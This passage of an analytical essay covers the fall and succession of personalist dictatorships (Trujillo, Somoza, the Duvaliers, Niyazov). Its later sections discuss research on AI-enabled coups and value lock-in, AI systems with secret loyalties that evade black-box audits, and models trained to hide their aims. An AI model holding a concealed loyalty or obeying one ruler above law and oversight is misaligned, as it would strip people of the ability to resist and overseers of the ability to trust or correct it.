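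Findings on rulers' deaths at first seem to conflict. Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2018), in *Why Dictatorships Fall*, find that a regime is especially likely to face a crisis after the death of a dictator who had concentrated power in his own hands. Yet Kendall-Taylor and Frantz (2016), in *When Dictators Die*, conclude that a dictator's death in office seldom gives a country the chance to change its regime. According to a summary of their study, *When dictators die, stability reigns* (2016), they examined all 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2012. The regime lasted through the following year in 87 per cent of these cases, compared with 43 per cent when dictators left in other ways.

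Frantz, who worked on both studies, reconciled them in a Meduza interview, *A very grim portrait* (2023). Of all dictatorships, personalist regimes are the most likely to be destabilised by a leader's death, but even they survive it about 80 per cent of the time.

Comparing deaths in office with other exits exaggerates how calming a ruler's death is. Good Authority reports a similar contrast for coups, which occurred in 6 per cent of the years when a dictator died in office and 32 per cent of the years when one left by other means. But those other means include coups, so part of the difference is true by definition. Rulers who die in office are also those nobody managed to remove, so their regimes were probably stronger to begin with. The 80 per cent survival rate is more useful than the comparison, though it covers all personalist regimes, not only sultanistic ones.

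Kendall-Taylor and Frantz studied personalist rulers since the Cold War who had held power for at least twenty years. They found that 40 per cent of those who left office did so by dying, rising to half among those aged 65 or over.

### Could AI end the succession problem?

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that a regime could keep its AI workforce permanently loyal by saving a copy of a perfectly loyal model and repeatedly replacing the workforce with fresh copies. They compare this with constitutions and scriptures, which help institutions last for centuries because people can copy the texts unchanged. They suggest that AI would let a regime store and copy the workers that carry out its rules as well as the rules themselves.

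Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman set out the longer case in *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022). Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Computers can store a detailed description of someone's values and correct copying errors, so the description need never change.
2. AI systems able to do any job that people do could interpret those values and act on them, without growing old.
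3. If one system began to depart from the values, others could detect this and restart it from a saved version.
4. If the institution that ran on these systems were also strong enough to defeat any outside enemy, it could pursue the same goals for millions of years.

They argue that this kind of lock-in is technically feasible, not that it will happen. So far only exact copying has been demonstrated, since anyone with a model's files can duplicate them. The other steps depend on AI systems that can run a government and on reliable ways to give them chosen goals, so applying the argument to a particular dictator is speculative.

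The fourth step excludes most of the rulers discussed here, because Finnveden and colleagues have in mind an institution backed by most of the world's economic and military power. An automated army might have suppressed the protesters in Santo Domingo in 1961, but it would not have ended the sanctions or defeated the United States Navy.

The ruler also has to give the system the right goals and be sure that he has done so. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) warn in *AI-Enabled Coups* that AI systems could have secret loyalties that are hard to detect. If an engineer hid a loyalty to someone else in the saved model, every new copy would contain it. While the ruler is alive, he may notice odd behaviour and have the model replaced, but after his death there may be nobody with both the motive and the authority to check.

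It is also unclear what a sultanistic ruler would want to preserve. A committed communist could leave instructions based on a doctrine, and an AI system could try to apply them to events he had not foreseen. Niyazov, who governed by decree and whim, might have ordered the system to keep the *Ruhnama* in schools and his statue in the centre of the capital, but nobody could have deduced from those orders how he would respond to a fall in the gas price. A system trained on his decisions could guess, but he would no longer be there to correct it. Finnveden and colleagues discuss simulating a person's mind in enough detail to consult it later, but nobody can do this for a human.

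Freezing the system would cause further problems, because its knowledge will slowly become outdated and opponents who obtain a copy can test it until they find its weaknesses. Letting the model keep learning would keep it useful, but its goals might shift. Restoring the saved version would undo that shift but also erase what the model had learned, unless its operators could separate the new knowledge from the changed goals.

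The most serious objection concerns who would control the system after the ruler's death. He could leave control to an heir, but the heir could then change the instructions, as Berdymukhammedov reversed Niyazov's. If he left it to a council, its members could fight over it. If he arranged for the system to take orders from nobody, no one could correct its mistakes, and everyone it disadvantaged would have a common interest in shutting it down. The technicians who ran its data centres would then be in much the same position as Rejepov in December 2006. They would not need a claim to rule if they could decide whose orders the armed forces followed. A ruler could try to automate the technicians' work as well, but he would have to trust whoever built the automation.

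A more modest use of AI seems more likely to help the ruler. He could instruct automated forces to obey a named heir, but only after his own death. The heir could not use them to take power early. He would command them as soon as the ruler died, so his rivals would have little time to act. MacAskill and Moorhouse think advanced AI might let people make binding commitments of this kind. Turkmenistan's constitution already had such a rule, but the security chiefs set it aside within hours because the guards obeyed them. Guards that could follow only the written rule would have made Ataýew acting president.

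Even this arrangement would give the heir a reason to want the ruler dead soon. The ruler could keep the name secret, but then control would pass to whoever could alter the record or decide when to report the death. According to the ancient historian Sima Qian, China's First Emperor died on a journey in 210 BC, leaving a letter that summoned his eldest son. His chief minister and a eunuch hid the death, replaced the letter with an order for the eldest son to kill himself, and put a younger son on the throne. Modern plotters would have to forge a medical record or a digital signature, which may be harder, but a ruler's doctors and security staff are well placed to try.

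AI might also postpone the problem by keeping the ruler alive. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that rapid scientific progress could greatly extend healthy life. Suppose the 70-year-old ruler in the invented example will live another thirty years instead of ten. If his son waited, he would take over at 65 and have 15 years in power, compared with an expected 27 if he attempts a coup now. Even if medicine also let the son rule until he was 100, waiting would give him 35 years in power and a coup an expected 39. A ruler who expected to live that long would have good reason not to name an heir.

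## How these regimes ended, and what followed

Anastasio Somoza Debayle and Jean-Claude Duvalier both inherited power without much trouble. Somoza flew out of Nicaragua in July 1979, and a revolutionary army entered the capital two days later. When Duvalier flew out of Haiti in February 1986, his own generals took over. Snyder designed a model to explain why such similar rulers had such different successors, and why others like them kept power for decades.

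### Who can remove the ruler

The model sorts people by what they are trying to achieve, whatever office they hold:

- Hard-liners want to keep the ruler in power whatever happens. They include the ruler himself and his inner circle.
- Soft-liners hold posts in the regime but think they can survive his fall. They may be as ruthless as he is.
- Moderates oppose him from outside and want only to remove him and his circle. Many are business owners whom his unpredictability has hurt.
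- Maximalists want to take over the state and remake it, and they refuse to work with anyone from the old regime.

A general can therefore change from a hard-liner to a soft-liner within a month. Moderates usually prefer to work with soft-liners, who also want limited change. If there are no soft-liners, or they look too weak to act, moderates may join the maximalists, who at least want the ruler gone and may have an army.

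The ruler's patronage largely determines how much room each group has to act. If it reaches deep into the army, disloyal officers cannot organise. If it also reaches landowners, business owners and professionals, few of them have a reason to join the opposition. Foreign support also matters, because a single powerful foreign patron may pay a ruler so well that he neglects his allies at home. That patron can later push him out, provided it finds a replacement it likes.

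| Regime | Patronage controls the army? | Patronage includes the elites? | Relies on one superpower? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiti under François Duvalier; Zaire until 1990 | Yes | Yes | No | Regime survives |
| Nicaragua under Somoza García | Yes | Yes | Yes | Regime survives |
| Nicaragua under Somoza Debayle; Batista's Cuba; Iran under the last Shah | Yes | No | Yes | Revolution |
| Zaire after 1990; Panama before the 1989 invasion | Yes | No | No | Stalemate between ruler and moderates |
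| Romania after 1985 | No | No | No | Army revolt, then civilians from the old regime |
| Haiti under Jean-Claude Duvalier; the Philippines under Marcos | No | No | Yes | Army revolt, then generals in Haiti and the civilian opposition in the Philippines |

A ruler who controls the army and keeps the elites on his side should survive. If he controls the army but shuts out the elites, opposition grows but finds no allies in the army. The result is revolution if maximalist opponents can defeat his army, and stalemate if they can't. If he has lost control of the army, officers can remove him. Civilians then take office if they are organised enough to insist on it; otherwise the officers keep power.

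Marcos and Jean-Claude Duvalier are useful to compare because they fell within three weeks of each other and share a row in the table. About 1,500 of the 13,500 officers in the Philippines had joined a reform movement, and some 300 began a coup on 22 February 1986. Marcos would probably have crushed them if the Catholic Church had not called tens of thousands of civilians into the streets to protect them. Most of these civilians supported Corazon Aquino, who had just run against Marcos in a fraudulent election. The rebels depended on her supporters, so they could hardly take power for themselves. No civilian in Haiti had a comparable following.

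The relationships in the table are not enough to predict who will succeed a ruler, so Snyder has to add the strength of each opposition group, which observers often learn only during the crisis. He also has only eleven cases for eight possible combinations, and none for the two in which a ruler has lost control of the army but kept the elites on his side.

### How Somoza ran out of allies

Somoza's last crisis began in September 1977, when he lifted a state of siege under American pressure over human rights and let newspapers criticise him again. *La Prensa*, edited by the moderate Conservative Pedro Joaquín Chamorro, began reporting on the regime's corruption. On 10 January 1978 gunmen shot Chamorro dead in Managua. Nobody proved that Somoza had ordered the murder, but many Nicaraguans blamed him. Business leaders shut their firms for about two weeks to try to force him to resign, but he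 waited, and the strike collapsed.

In August guerrillas of the Sandinista National Liberation Front, a revolutionary movement named after Sandino, seized the National Palace while the legislature was meeting. Somoza paid a ransom, released dozens of prisoners and let the guerrillas fly to Panama. Within days he arrested a group of guardsmen, including Lieutenant Colonel Bernardino Larios, on suspicion of planning a coup. The National Guard therefore had a few potential soft-liners, but Somoza caught them before they could act. When several towns rose against him in September, the Guard bombed them and retook them one by one.

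Washington wanted Somoza to leave without letting the Sandinistas take over. From October, mediators from the United States, Guatemala and the Dominican Republic tried to arrange his departure, and later a vote on whether he should stay. Some of his opponents walked out of the talks because the mediators' plans would have preserved the Guard. Somoza rejected the final terms in January 1979, and the United States ended military aid the next month. The moderates had now tried both a strike and negotiations, and only the Sandinistas still had a realistic chance of removing him.

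The Sandinistas began their final offensive at the end of May. In June they announced a five-member provisional government that included Alfonso Robelo, a businessman, and Violeta Chamorro, the editor's widow. The United States asked the Organization of American States (OAS) to send a peacekeeping force, which might have kept the Sandinistas from taking the capital. The other members refused, and on 23 June the OAS called for Somoza's immediate replacement.

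Somoza left for Miami on 17 July. The US government expected his stand-in, Francisco Urcuyo, to hand power to the new government, but Urcuyo announced that he would finish Somoza's term. The Guard had fought hard until Somoza left, but without its commander it collapsed within about two days, and the Sandinistas entered Managua on 19 July.

Snyder's explanation fits these events well. Corruption and shared guilt had tied the Guard to Somoza, so it produced no soft-liners strong enough to replace him. Snyder adds, following other researchers, that American demands for reform and restraint weakened Somoza without producing a successor. The Guard showed little restraint, since it bombed Nicaraguan towns. But once military aid ended, Somoza's supporters and opponents knew that Washington no longer backed him.

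Poverty alone cannot explain revolutions, because most poor countries have never had one. *Explaining Revolutions in the Contemporary Third World* (Goodwin and Skocpol, 1989) argued that revolutionaries tend to win against governments that shut almost everyone out of politics, especially personal dictatorships, such as Somoza's in Nicaragua, and colonies under direct foreign rule, such as Algeria. These governments give people with very different views a common enemy. A landowner, a priest and a Marxist student may agree only that the ruler must go. An elected government seldom faces such a broad coalition because its opponents can hope to vote it out, and a dictatorship that excludes fewer people can buy off some of its opponents.

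Research on revolutions had concentrated on Nicaragua, Cuba and Iran, where revolutionaries won. Snyder points out that Marcos in the Philippines and Jean-Claude Duvalier in Haiti also excluded their elites and relied on the United States, yet neither fell to revolutionaries. In those two countries the army could act against the ruler, which it could not do in Nicaragua, Cuba or Iran. Snyder also stresses that even when a dictator is hated, someone has to build the revolutionary movement. The Sandinistas did so partly by drawing on Nicaraguan nationalism and the memory of Sandino.

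### How Haiti's generals removed Duvalier

Jean-Claude Duvalier lost his father's supporters partly by choice. In 1980 he married Michèle Bennett, who came from a light-skinned business family, and he began to favour families like hers over the black middle class that had supported his father. His new supporters had fewer ties to the countryside, where most Haitians lived, so his control of the villages weakened. They also demanded larger rewards, and he needed American aid to pay them, which made him more dependent on Washington.

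A series of disasters then hit the peasants. After swine fever broke out in 1981, the government ordered the slaughter of their pigs, which many families kept as savings. In 1985 a drought cut food production by a fifth. Chehabi and Linz observe that disasters are unusually damaging to these regimes because they expose the government's incompetence and often tempt it to steal relief aid. Mexico's government was also corrupt, but it survived the 1985 earthquake because it had working institutions.

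Food riots broke out in 1984. Local Catholic groups, known as the *ti legliz* or "little church", helped turn discontent into organised protest. Duvalier responded in 1985 by allowing political parties, provided they accepted him as president for life. He then held a referendum, which officially passed with 99.98 per cent of the vote. That November, security forces shot dead three schoolboys in the town of Gonaïves, and protests spread across the country.

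General Henri Namphy and other officers had already begun sounding out their colleagues to find men who would help remove Jean-Claude Duvalier without bloodshed, or at least refuse to fight for him at the end. They also arranged for the army to take back officers he had dismissed. Duvalier's spies did not discover the plot, though those of his father, François, probably would have.

The United States was secretly talking to the officers. On 29 January 1986 it announced that it would withhold $26 million in aid, and it promised concessions to those who helped remove Duvalier. Namphy used these promises to persuade the leaders of the Tonton Macoutes to abandon him. On the night of 6 February Duvalier boarded an American military plane for France.

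The protests made it look as though Duvalier's rule was over, the American announcement confirmed it, and Namphy's bargain with the Macoutes deprived Duvalier of the men most likely to fight for him. The protests alone did not defeat him, and the officers had disliked him for years without acting. Years of killing, exile and bribery had left no opposition party able to challenge the army, so Namphy's officers formed the next government.

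### Trujillo: killed by men from his own system

Snyder lists the Dominican Republic among the countries where sultanistic rule gave way to civilian government, but does not analyse the case. By Snyder's criteria, Trujillo resembled Somoza Debayle. Trujillo controlled his officers, had shut most businessmen out of the economy and depended on the United States for his sugar income. Snyder's model would therefore predict either a revolution or, if revolutionaries were weak, a stalemate.

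Trujillo's revolutionary opponents were weak. In June 1959 Dominican exiles landed from Cuba, and his forces killed or captured nearly all of them. But Castro's victory had changed American thinking. Rabe explains that officials feared a hated dictator would drive his opponents towards communism, and that his sudden fall would give communists a chance to take power. In April 1960 President Eisenhower approved a plan to persuade Trujillo to leave and to find moderate successors. American visitors discussed a comfortable exile with him, perhaps in Portugal or Morocco, supported by a trust fund. Trujillo refused, telling one of them, "I'll never go out of here unless I go on a stretcher."

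At a meeting on 13 May, Eisenhower said he would like to see Castro and Trujillo "both sawed off". The CIA then proposed sending Trujillo's opponents twelve untraceable rifles with telescopic sights and 500 rounds of ammunition, but never delivered them. In July Henry Dearborn, the American diplomat who dealt with the conspirators, reported that they were not ready for any revolutionary action except assassination. In August, after Trujillo's agents tried to kill Venezuela's president, the United States broke off diplomatic relations with the Dominican Republic.

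By January 1961 the capital was full of talk about plots and the government's shaky finances. The Department of State's *Telegram From the Consulate General in the Dominican Republic* (1961) reported that an underground contact had asked a consulate officer for four hand grenades. Eisenhower was then preparing an invasion of Cuba by exiles, and he thought Latin American governments would support it only if he also acted against Trujillo. On 3 January he told officials to "do as much as we can and quickly about Trujillo." Nine days later they approved small arms for the conspirators. Pistols arrived in the diplomatic pouch, and Dearborn added carbines that military guards had left at the consulate.

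The failed Bay of Pigs invasion in April made the new Kennedy administration more cautious. On 5 May Kennedy ruled that the United States should not start Trujillo's overthrow before it knew who would replace him. The CIA had already shipped machine guns to the consulate, but it refused to let Dearborn hand them over. On 29 May Washington cabled him that the United States could not condone assassination, though it also wanted to stay on good terms with the conspirators if they succeeded.

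They acted the next evening, when seven men ambushed Trujillo's car on the road to San Cristóbal and shot him. Their leader was Antonio de la Maza, whose brother Octavio, a pilot, had died in prison after the kidnapping of Jesús de Galíndez. Officials had produced a supposed suicide note in which Octavio took the blame for the death of Murphy, the American who had flown Galíndez to the Dominican Republic. Another of the gunmen, Lieutenant Amado García Guerrero, served in Trujillo's guard.

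The second half of the plan failed. General Román, the head of the armed forces, had agreed to seize power once he saw the body. A former intelligence chief who had heard the shooting reached him before the conspirators did. Román went with him to a military base and never ordered the takeover. The secret police soon caught most of the plotters, including Román.

A US Senate committee investigated the affair in 1975 and found that American officials had become entangled in plotting that led to Trujillo's death, as Horrock reported in *Senate Panel, Reporting on C.I.A., Asserts U.S. Aides Were Involved in Plots*. It found no evidence that any foreign leader had died in a plot that American officials had started. The committee could not agree on who had authorised the American involvement. Rabe thinks the record of the May 1960 meeting makes Eisenhower's approval more likely. Evidence conflicts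 on whether the gunmen carried any of the American weapons. The Americans encouraged and armed the conspirators, but the conspirators had their own motives and went ahead after Washington had tried to slow them down.

Trujillo's control of the army did not protect him from seven men with a few cars, who hardly needed an organisation to kill him. They were unable to replace him, and Román could not take over, partly because Trujillo had kept any general from building a following. Sanctions, American warships and an air force revolt forced out the rest of the family in November. Panama is the closest match among Snyder's cases because a foreign power also broke the stalemate there.

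### Niyazov: no revolt to put down

Niyazov survived his most serious known crisis without losing control of any part of the state. His government said that gunmen fired on his motorcade in Ashgabat in November 2002, and it blamed Boris Shikhmuradov, a former foreign minister who had joined the opposition abroad and returned secretly. Shikhmuradov confessed on television and received a life sentence. Some exiles suspected that the government had staged or provoked the attack, and accounts still conflict. Niyazov used the incident to justify a wave of arrests.

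The model can explain Niyazov's survival, but only after a debatable judgement about how far his patronage reached. Turkmenistan had hardly any independent business class to include or exclude. If we count everyone who relied on the state for a job or a house, his patronage reached deep into society, and the model correctly predicts that he would survive. If we count only those who shared in the gas money, he looks more like Mobutu after 1990, and the model predicts a stalemate with the moderates. But moderates had no organisation inside the country. Officials such as Shikhmuradov could oppose Niyazov openly only after they had left, and from abroad they could do little to win over his guards.

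Chehabi and Linz argue that religious groups often lead the opposition to sultanistic rulers because few other organisations survive. In Nicaragua and Haiti, local Catholic communities turned against the ruler first and many bishops followed. Niyazov, by contrast, put the *Ruhnama* in mosques alongside the Koran and dismissed the country's chief mufti, whom a court sentenced to 22 years in prison in 2004. Foreign pressure was also weak. Russia controlled his pipelines, but it was buying his gas and had no obvious reason to want him replaced.

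### Why these rulers seldom negotiate

Somoza lifted censorship and Duvalier legalised parties, and both had lost power within two years. They may have made these concessions because they were already in trouble, so the timing does not prove that reform brought them down. Chehabi and Linz explain why reform probably made their position worse. A military junta can hold an election and return to barracks, where the army remains strong enough to protect its members. A ruling party can let rivals compete and hope to win again later. But a sultanistic ruler has often held rigged elections for years, so another election proves little. Because courts and officers answer to him, nobody neutral can guarantee an agreement.

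Moderates who accept the ruler's offer risk looking foolish or bought, and maximalists can use this against them. The opposition usually demands that he leave and often that he stand trial, so he cannot expect a quiet retirement. Once he lets people speak, everyone can also see how few would defend him.

Geddes and colleagues examined whether leaders went into exile, went to prison or were killed immediately after losing power. Of the ousted personalist leaders, 69 per cent suffered one of these fates, compared with 37 per cent of those in dominant-party regimes. The next table covers leaders who fell together with their regimes. A "good fate" means a leader avoided all three fates.

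| Type of regime | Good fate if a new dictatorship followed | Good fate if democracy followed | Chance of holding on below which negotiating is safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalist | 16 per cent | 36 per cent | 24 per cent |
| Military | 37 per cent | 63 per cent | 41 per cent |
| Dominant-party | 36 per cent | 80 per cent | 69 per cent |

The last column is a rough calculation from the other two. Suppose a ruler cares only about avoiding exile, prison and death. If he fights, he keeps power with probability *p*. If he loses, a new dictatorship takes over and he has a chance *a* of a good fate. If he negotiates, democracy follows and his chance is *d*. Negotiating is safer when

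*d* > *p* + (1 − *p*) × *a*, or *p* < (*d* − *a*)/(1 − *a*)

For a personalist ruler this gives 0.20/0.84, or about 24 per cent, so he should keep fighting if he has at least a one in four chance of winning. A party leader should negotiate unless his chance is better than about two in three. The calculation exaggerates the danger of leaving because it counts Duvalier's comfortable exile in France as no better than execution. Leaders who agreed to go may also have been less hated than those who refused.

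Geddes and colleagues conclude that outsiders who want a personalist ruler to leave will probably have to cut his aid and also offer him safe exile. Marcos and Duvalier accepted such offers, but Trujillo did not. Exile can also turn out badly. Somoza moved to Paraguay, where left-wing gunmen killed him in September 1980. Duvalier returned to Haiti in 2011 and died there three years later, before any court tried him for his regime's crimes.

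### How the fall affects what comes next

Rulers who will not negotiate usually have to be forced out. Geddes and colleagues found that coups, uprisings, rebellions or invasions ended more than 80 per cent of the personalist regimes that fell, and over 60 per cent of dominant-party regimes. Among dictatorships of all kinds, fewer than one in five forced endings led to democracy, compared with nearly three-quarters of endings through an election or a change of rules by insiders. Collapses without deaths were also more likely to lead to democracy than violent ones.

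These comparisons do not adjust for other differences between countries. A country with weak courts and few independent organisations may be more likely to have a violent collapse and less likely to become democratic afterwards, even if the violence itself makes no difference. Geddes and colleagues say they cannot separate these explanations.

Their forecast for the Arab uprisings of 2011 shows that the way a regime falls may matter a great deal. Going by regime type alone, they gave Tunisia and Egypt each a 67 per cent chance of democracy, and Libya and Yemen each 50 per cent, which implies two or three democracies out of four. They warned that violence would lower these odds, and thought Tunisia the most likely to succeed because its transition had been less bloody. Only Tunisia remained a democracy for several years, until its president suspended parliament in 2021.

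Most personalist regimes survive the ruler's death, although *Authoritarian Breakdown* (Geddes 2004) argued that they tend to collapse when the ruler dies or falls seriously ill. Its other claim, that they tend to collapse when an economic disaster leaves the ruler with nothing to give his supporters, fits Zaire, where Mobutu's network of clients weakened after foreign governments cut off aid.

In later work, *Conclusion and Policy Implications*, Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2018) conclude that the more arbitrary, violent and paranoid a personalist ruler is, the more likely his overthrow is to lead to another dictatorship, a civil war or a failed state. They expect the most violence where the ruler relied on a narrow ethnic, clan or religious group. Syria has since fitted this pattern. Bashar al-Assad fled to Moscow in December 2024, less than two weeks after rebels began their final offensive.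 The following March, fighters aligned with the new government killed hundreds of civilians from his Alawite minority.

### What each country got next

The Dominican Republic held a free election in December 1962 and chose Juan Bosch, a writer who had spent most of Trujillo's rule in exile. The army overthrew him after seven months. When his supporters tried to restore him in 1965, civil war broke out and the United States sent in more than 20,000 troops. Joaquín Balaguer, Trujillo's last stand-in president, won the next election. The state had taken over Trujillo's sugar mills and factories, so Balaguer controlled an enormous number of jobs. He stayed in office until 1978, when he accepted defeat under American pressure. He was president again from 1986 to 1996.

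Haiti's generals received the $26 million that Washington had withheld, plus $10 million in emergency aid, which included $400,000 of riot equipment. Gunmen attacked voters at the first election, in November 1987, and the government cancelled it. In 1990 Haitians elected Jean-Bertrand Aristide, a priest from the *ti legliz*. He replaced many officers and planned a civilian police force and a presidential guard with European training. The army saw both as threats and removed him in September 1991, with the approval of many rich Haitians. American troops brought him back in 1994, and he disbanded the army the following year. In January 2023 the terms of Haiti's last elected senators expired while gangs controlled much of the capital.

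In Nicaragua the moderates lost influence quickly. Robelo and Violeta Chamorro left the provisional government in April 1980, and the United States later financed an armed rebellion by former guardsmen and other opponents of the Sandinistas. Chamorro won the presidency in 1990, and the Sandinistas accepted the result. But Chehabi and Linz note that leaders still shared power with relatives. Daniel Ortega had been president while his brother Humberto commanded the army, much as the Somoza brothers had divided these posts, and Chamorro let her son-in-law run much of the government. Daniel Ortega returned to office in 2007, and in 2025 a new constitution made his wife, Rosario Murillo, co-president.

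Turkmenistan had no break at all, and Niyazov's presidency passed to Berdymukhammedov and then to his son.

Chehabi and Linz blame much of this on what the rulers did to their countries. A new president needs judges, police and officers who will obey the law under any government, but the old ruler promoted people who would obey him. Opponents who have spent years suspecting one another of spying for him find it hard to work together. The new government also inherits some tools of personal rule. Balaguer could reward his followers with jobs in companies that Trujillo had seized, and Berdymukhammedov could dismiss any minister he liked.

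Snyder notes that Haiti's army had dominated politics for about 150 years before François Duvalier weakened it, so the generals' return in 1986 restored an older pattern. Snyder also argues that divided societies, weak elites and foreign interference helped rulers like Duvalier take over. If so, weak institutions were partly a cause of sultanistic rule, and the rulers did not create all of the weakness they left behind.

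Neither explanation fits all four countries. Trujillo controlled his country at least as thoroughly as Somoza or either Duvalier, yet the Dominican Republic has had the most democratic government of the four in recent decades. Its history of debt and American occupation was also much like Nicaragua's. Events after the ruler fell must also have mattered. Balaguer governed harshly at first, but he left office after losing in 1978, and after a disputed election in 1994 he agreed to cut his last term to two years. Dominican presidents have since handed over power to elected successors several times, including some from rival parties.

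## Whether AI could replace the soldiers and officials a ruler needs

Jean-Claude Duvalier fell once his officers decided that the army could do without him. Somoza's National Guard never turned against him, but it was too small to hold the whole country and fell apart when he left. Both rulers depended on thousands of people who could refuse an order, change sides or go home. Several writers argue that AI could end this dependence by letting a ruler replace these people with machines.

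### The argument and its steps

Davidson and colleagues set out the fullest version. They mainly ask how a small group could seize power, even in an established democracy, but most of their reasoning also applies to a dictator who wants to keep it. The argument has four steps:

1. Rulers depend on many people, who can refuse to cooperate.
2. AI systems could do those people's work.
3. Someone could make the systems loyal to one person, openly or secretly.
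4. Refusal by many people would then no longer restrain that person.

History supports the claim that rulers depend on people. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) points out that a government cannot harm its security forces too badly, or the part of the population they come from, because the forces could overthrow it or stand by while others did. Paine describes the same two kinds of disloyalty. Individual soldiers and police officers can also refuse particular orders.

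Conscience seems to have restrained these regimes very little. Guardsmen bombed Nicaraguan towns, and Haitian officers shot nineteen of their colleagues on François Duvalier's orders. Men deserted a ruler more readily when they expected him to lose. In the AXRP interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson cites Naunihal Singh's explanation, from his book *Seizing Power*, that soldiers want to avoid fighting one another, so in a crisis each tries to join the side he thinks the others will support. An army that has obeyed for decades can therefore change sides overnight. A machine has no career to protect under the next government, so an automated force might not switch sides in this way.

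Whether AI could do all the work is speculative. Davidson and colleagues assume systems that surpass the best human experts at tasks such as planning and weapons design, and that can control robots able to replace soldiers. They estimate that by 2030 an AI company could run millions or even billions of copies of such a system, if each copy needed about as much computation as a human brain. That would be plenty for the work of clerks and analysts, but replacing soldiers would also require building the robots. A ruler might not need to automate everything, though. Davidson told AXRP that a loyal tenth of the armed forces could be enough if the rest did nothing.

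An AI system has a singular loyalty if it obeys one person above the law or the institution that runs it. Davidson and colleagues expect people in democracies to press for systems that follow the law, but they give three reasons why leaders might still get systems loyal to them. A head of state can argue that military systems should obey the commander-in-chief. It is hard to specify what a system should do when a president and a court disagree about what is legal. And in a crisis, a government may deploy systems before anyone has settled such questions.

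A sultanistic ruler would hardly need these excuses. Niyazov could have ordered machines built to obey only him, and no court or newspaper in Turkmenistan would have objected. Davidson thinks the leaders of present-day autocracies are already at least halfway there.

A system with a secret loyalty appears to serve the institution that runs it but works for someone else. Davidson and colleagues worry most about the executives of companies that build advanced AI. Researchers have already trained models to hide their aims, although in April 2025 Davidson and colleagues described this deception as basic and easy to discover. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) reported that tests of a model's outward behaviour can miss a loyalty that researchers have deliberately given it. For a sultanistic ruler, who can demand loyalty openly, secret loyalty is mainly a danger, because his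 AI supplier might use it against him.

If all these steps hold, a ruler no longer needs many people's consent. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), which examines how companies use AI systems internally, likewise argues that a coup using advanced AI would not need as many conspirators as an ordinary coup. Davidson and colleagues add that a new ruler could then replace even the allies who had helped him. Heather Roff, who studies autonomous weapons, argued in Duck of Minerva's *autonomous weapons and incentives for oppression* (2016) that a dictator whose enforcers need no pay or favours could frighten his winning coalition instead of rewarding it.

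### Officials, and the jobs that tie people to the ruler

AI could probably replace office workers before it could replace soldiers, because office work needs no robots. Davidson and colleagues note that governments often lack the staff to use their legal powers fully. A leader could use cheap AI labour to check every tax return and building permit, and then enforce the rules only against his opponents.

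Software that reported accurately would appeal to a ruler like Niyazov, whose governors made up harvest figures. Kulveit and colleagues observe that AI systems, if a government can control them, do not take bribes or build their own followings. But in a sultanistic regime, jobs and bribes help keep people loyal. Somoza's guardsmen put up with modest pay because they could take bribes, and Trujillo's public employees had families that depended on their jobs.

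A ruler who replaced his customs officers with software would collect more of the duties. He would also have hundreds of former officers with no reason to support him, and the cronies who got them those jobs would have less to offer their own clients. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (Veitch, 2025) predicts that automation will leave authoritarian governments with more redundant and discontented citizens to manage. A careful ruler would probably automate the treasury and the intelligence files, where dishonesty harms him most, and leave many other jobs alone. He could safely automate the rest only if he already had armed machines to protect him from the people he dismissed.

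### The three falls, replayed with obedient machines

In this thought experiment, each ruler has an automated force that does the work of his guards, soldiers and secret police about as well as they did, and obeys only him. His income, his enemies and his relations with Washington stay as they were. Everything about the machines is speculative.

An automated army would have helped Jean-Claude Duvalier most. General Namphy began his plot by sounding out other officers, and there would have been few to approach. His later bargain with the leaders of the Tonton Macoutes would have achieved nothing, because Duvalier would no longer have depended on their men for protection. But the food shortages would still have happened, and the protests and the loss of American aid probably would have too. Duvalier could probably have stayed in the palace after February 1986, with less money and much of the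 country against him.

Snyder's model suggests that if Haiti's army had been unable to act against Duvalier, the country would have resembled Somoza's Nicaragua, where the result was revolution. But Haiti had no comparable guerrilla movement, so a stalemate seems more likely, though a long one would have given guerrillas time to organise. Duvalier might have left anyway, since he was 34 and rich and had an American plane waiting for him.

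Automated guards might not have saved Trujillo on the evening he was assassinated in May 1961. They could probably have fought off seven men with a few cars, and Lieutenant García Guerrero, one of the plotters, would not have had a job in Trujillo's guard. But Trujillo had plenty of human guards and left them behind that evening, travelling with only his chauffeur. He might have left the machines behind too.

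If Trujillo had still died, the machines would have been useless to his family unless they obeyed someone else. If he had arranged for control to pass to his son Ramfis, no air force general could have used them to rebel in November. But the family would still have faced sanctions, protests and American warships. Ramfis left partly because he could live comfortably abroad, and having machines that obeyed him would not have changed that. If he had handed control to his uncles, they might have held out longer, perhaps until the United States had to choose between landing troops and backing down.

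Somoza Debayle would have gained least from obedient machines, because his soldiers already obeyed him. The National Guard fought until he flew to Miami, and the few officers he suspected of plotting never got the chance to act. If the machines had been no more numerous or effective than the guardsmen, he would probably have lost in much the same way.

With many more machines, Somoza might have held every rebellious town at once. A larger human army could have done that too, if he had been able to pay and trust it. The machines would have needed spare parts as well as ammunition, and the United States had ended military aid. Unlike the Guard, they would not have demanded bribes, so Nicaraguans might have hated them less. The Guard collapsed within two days of his departure. Machines would not have, and Somoza could have kept sending them orders from Miami for as long as the American government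 allowed it.

One weakness of the replay is that only the ruler has machines. The Sandinistas might have had some too, and the United States certainly would have. The replay also leaves out how people would have behaved if they had known that the army could not change sides. Some Haitian protesters cheered the army in 1986, presumably because they hoped the soldiers would help them. Without that hope, fewer people might have protested.

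### A new palace guard

Akmurad Rejepov's guards helped decide who ruled Turkmenistan after Niyazov. If machines replaced such men, the power to choose the next ruler might pass to those who build, update and repair the machines. Severini (2026) argues in *War by Other Means* that robotic warfare is already moving power from citizens to companies.

Severini's evidence comes from suppliers' disputes with governments. In 2018 Google left Project Maven, a Pentagon AI programme, after its employees protested. Elon Musk denied Ukraine the use of his Starlink satellite service in the waters off Crimea. During the recent war with Iran, the Pentagon and SpaceX, which runs Starlink, argued over the subscription the military needed to control its drones, and the cost of each drone doubled. Severini doubts that a government would gain much by seizing such a company, because the company's value lies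 in skilled people who can leave.

A sultanistic ruler would have fewer scruples. Trujillo would hardly have let an engineer resign without punishment. Fear might keep the engineer at work, but it would also discourage him from reporting a fault he had caused, so the ruler might not learn about it until the machines failed.

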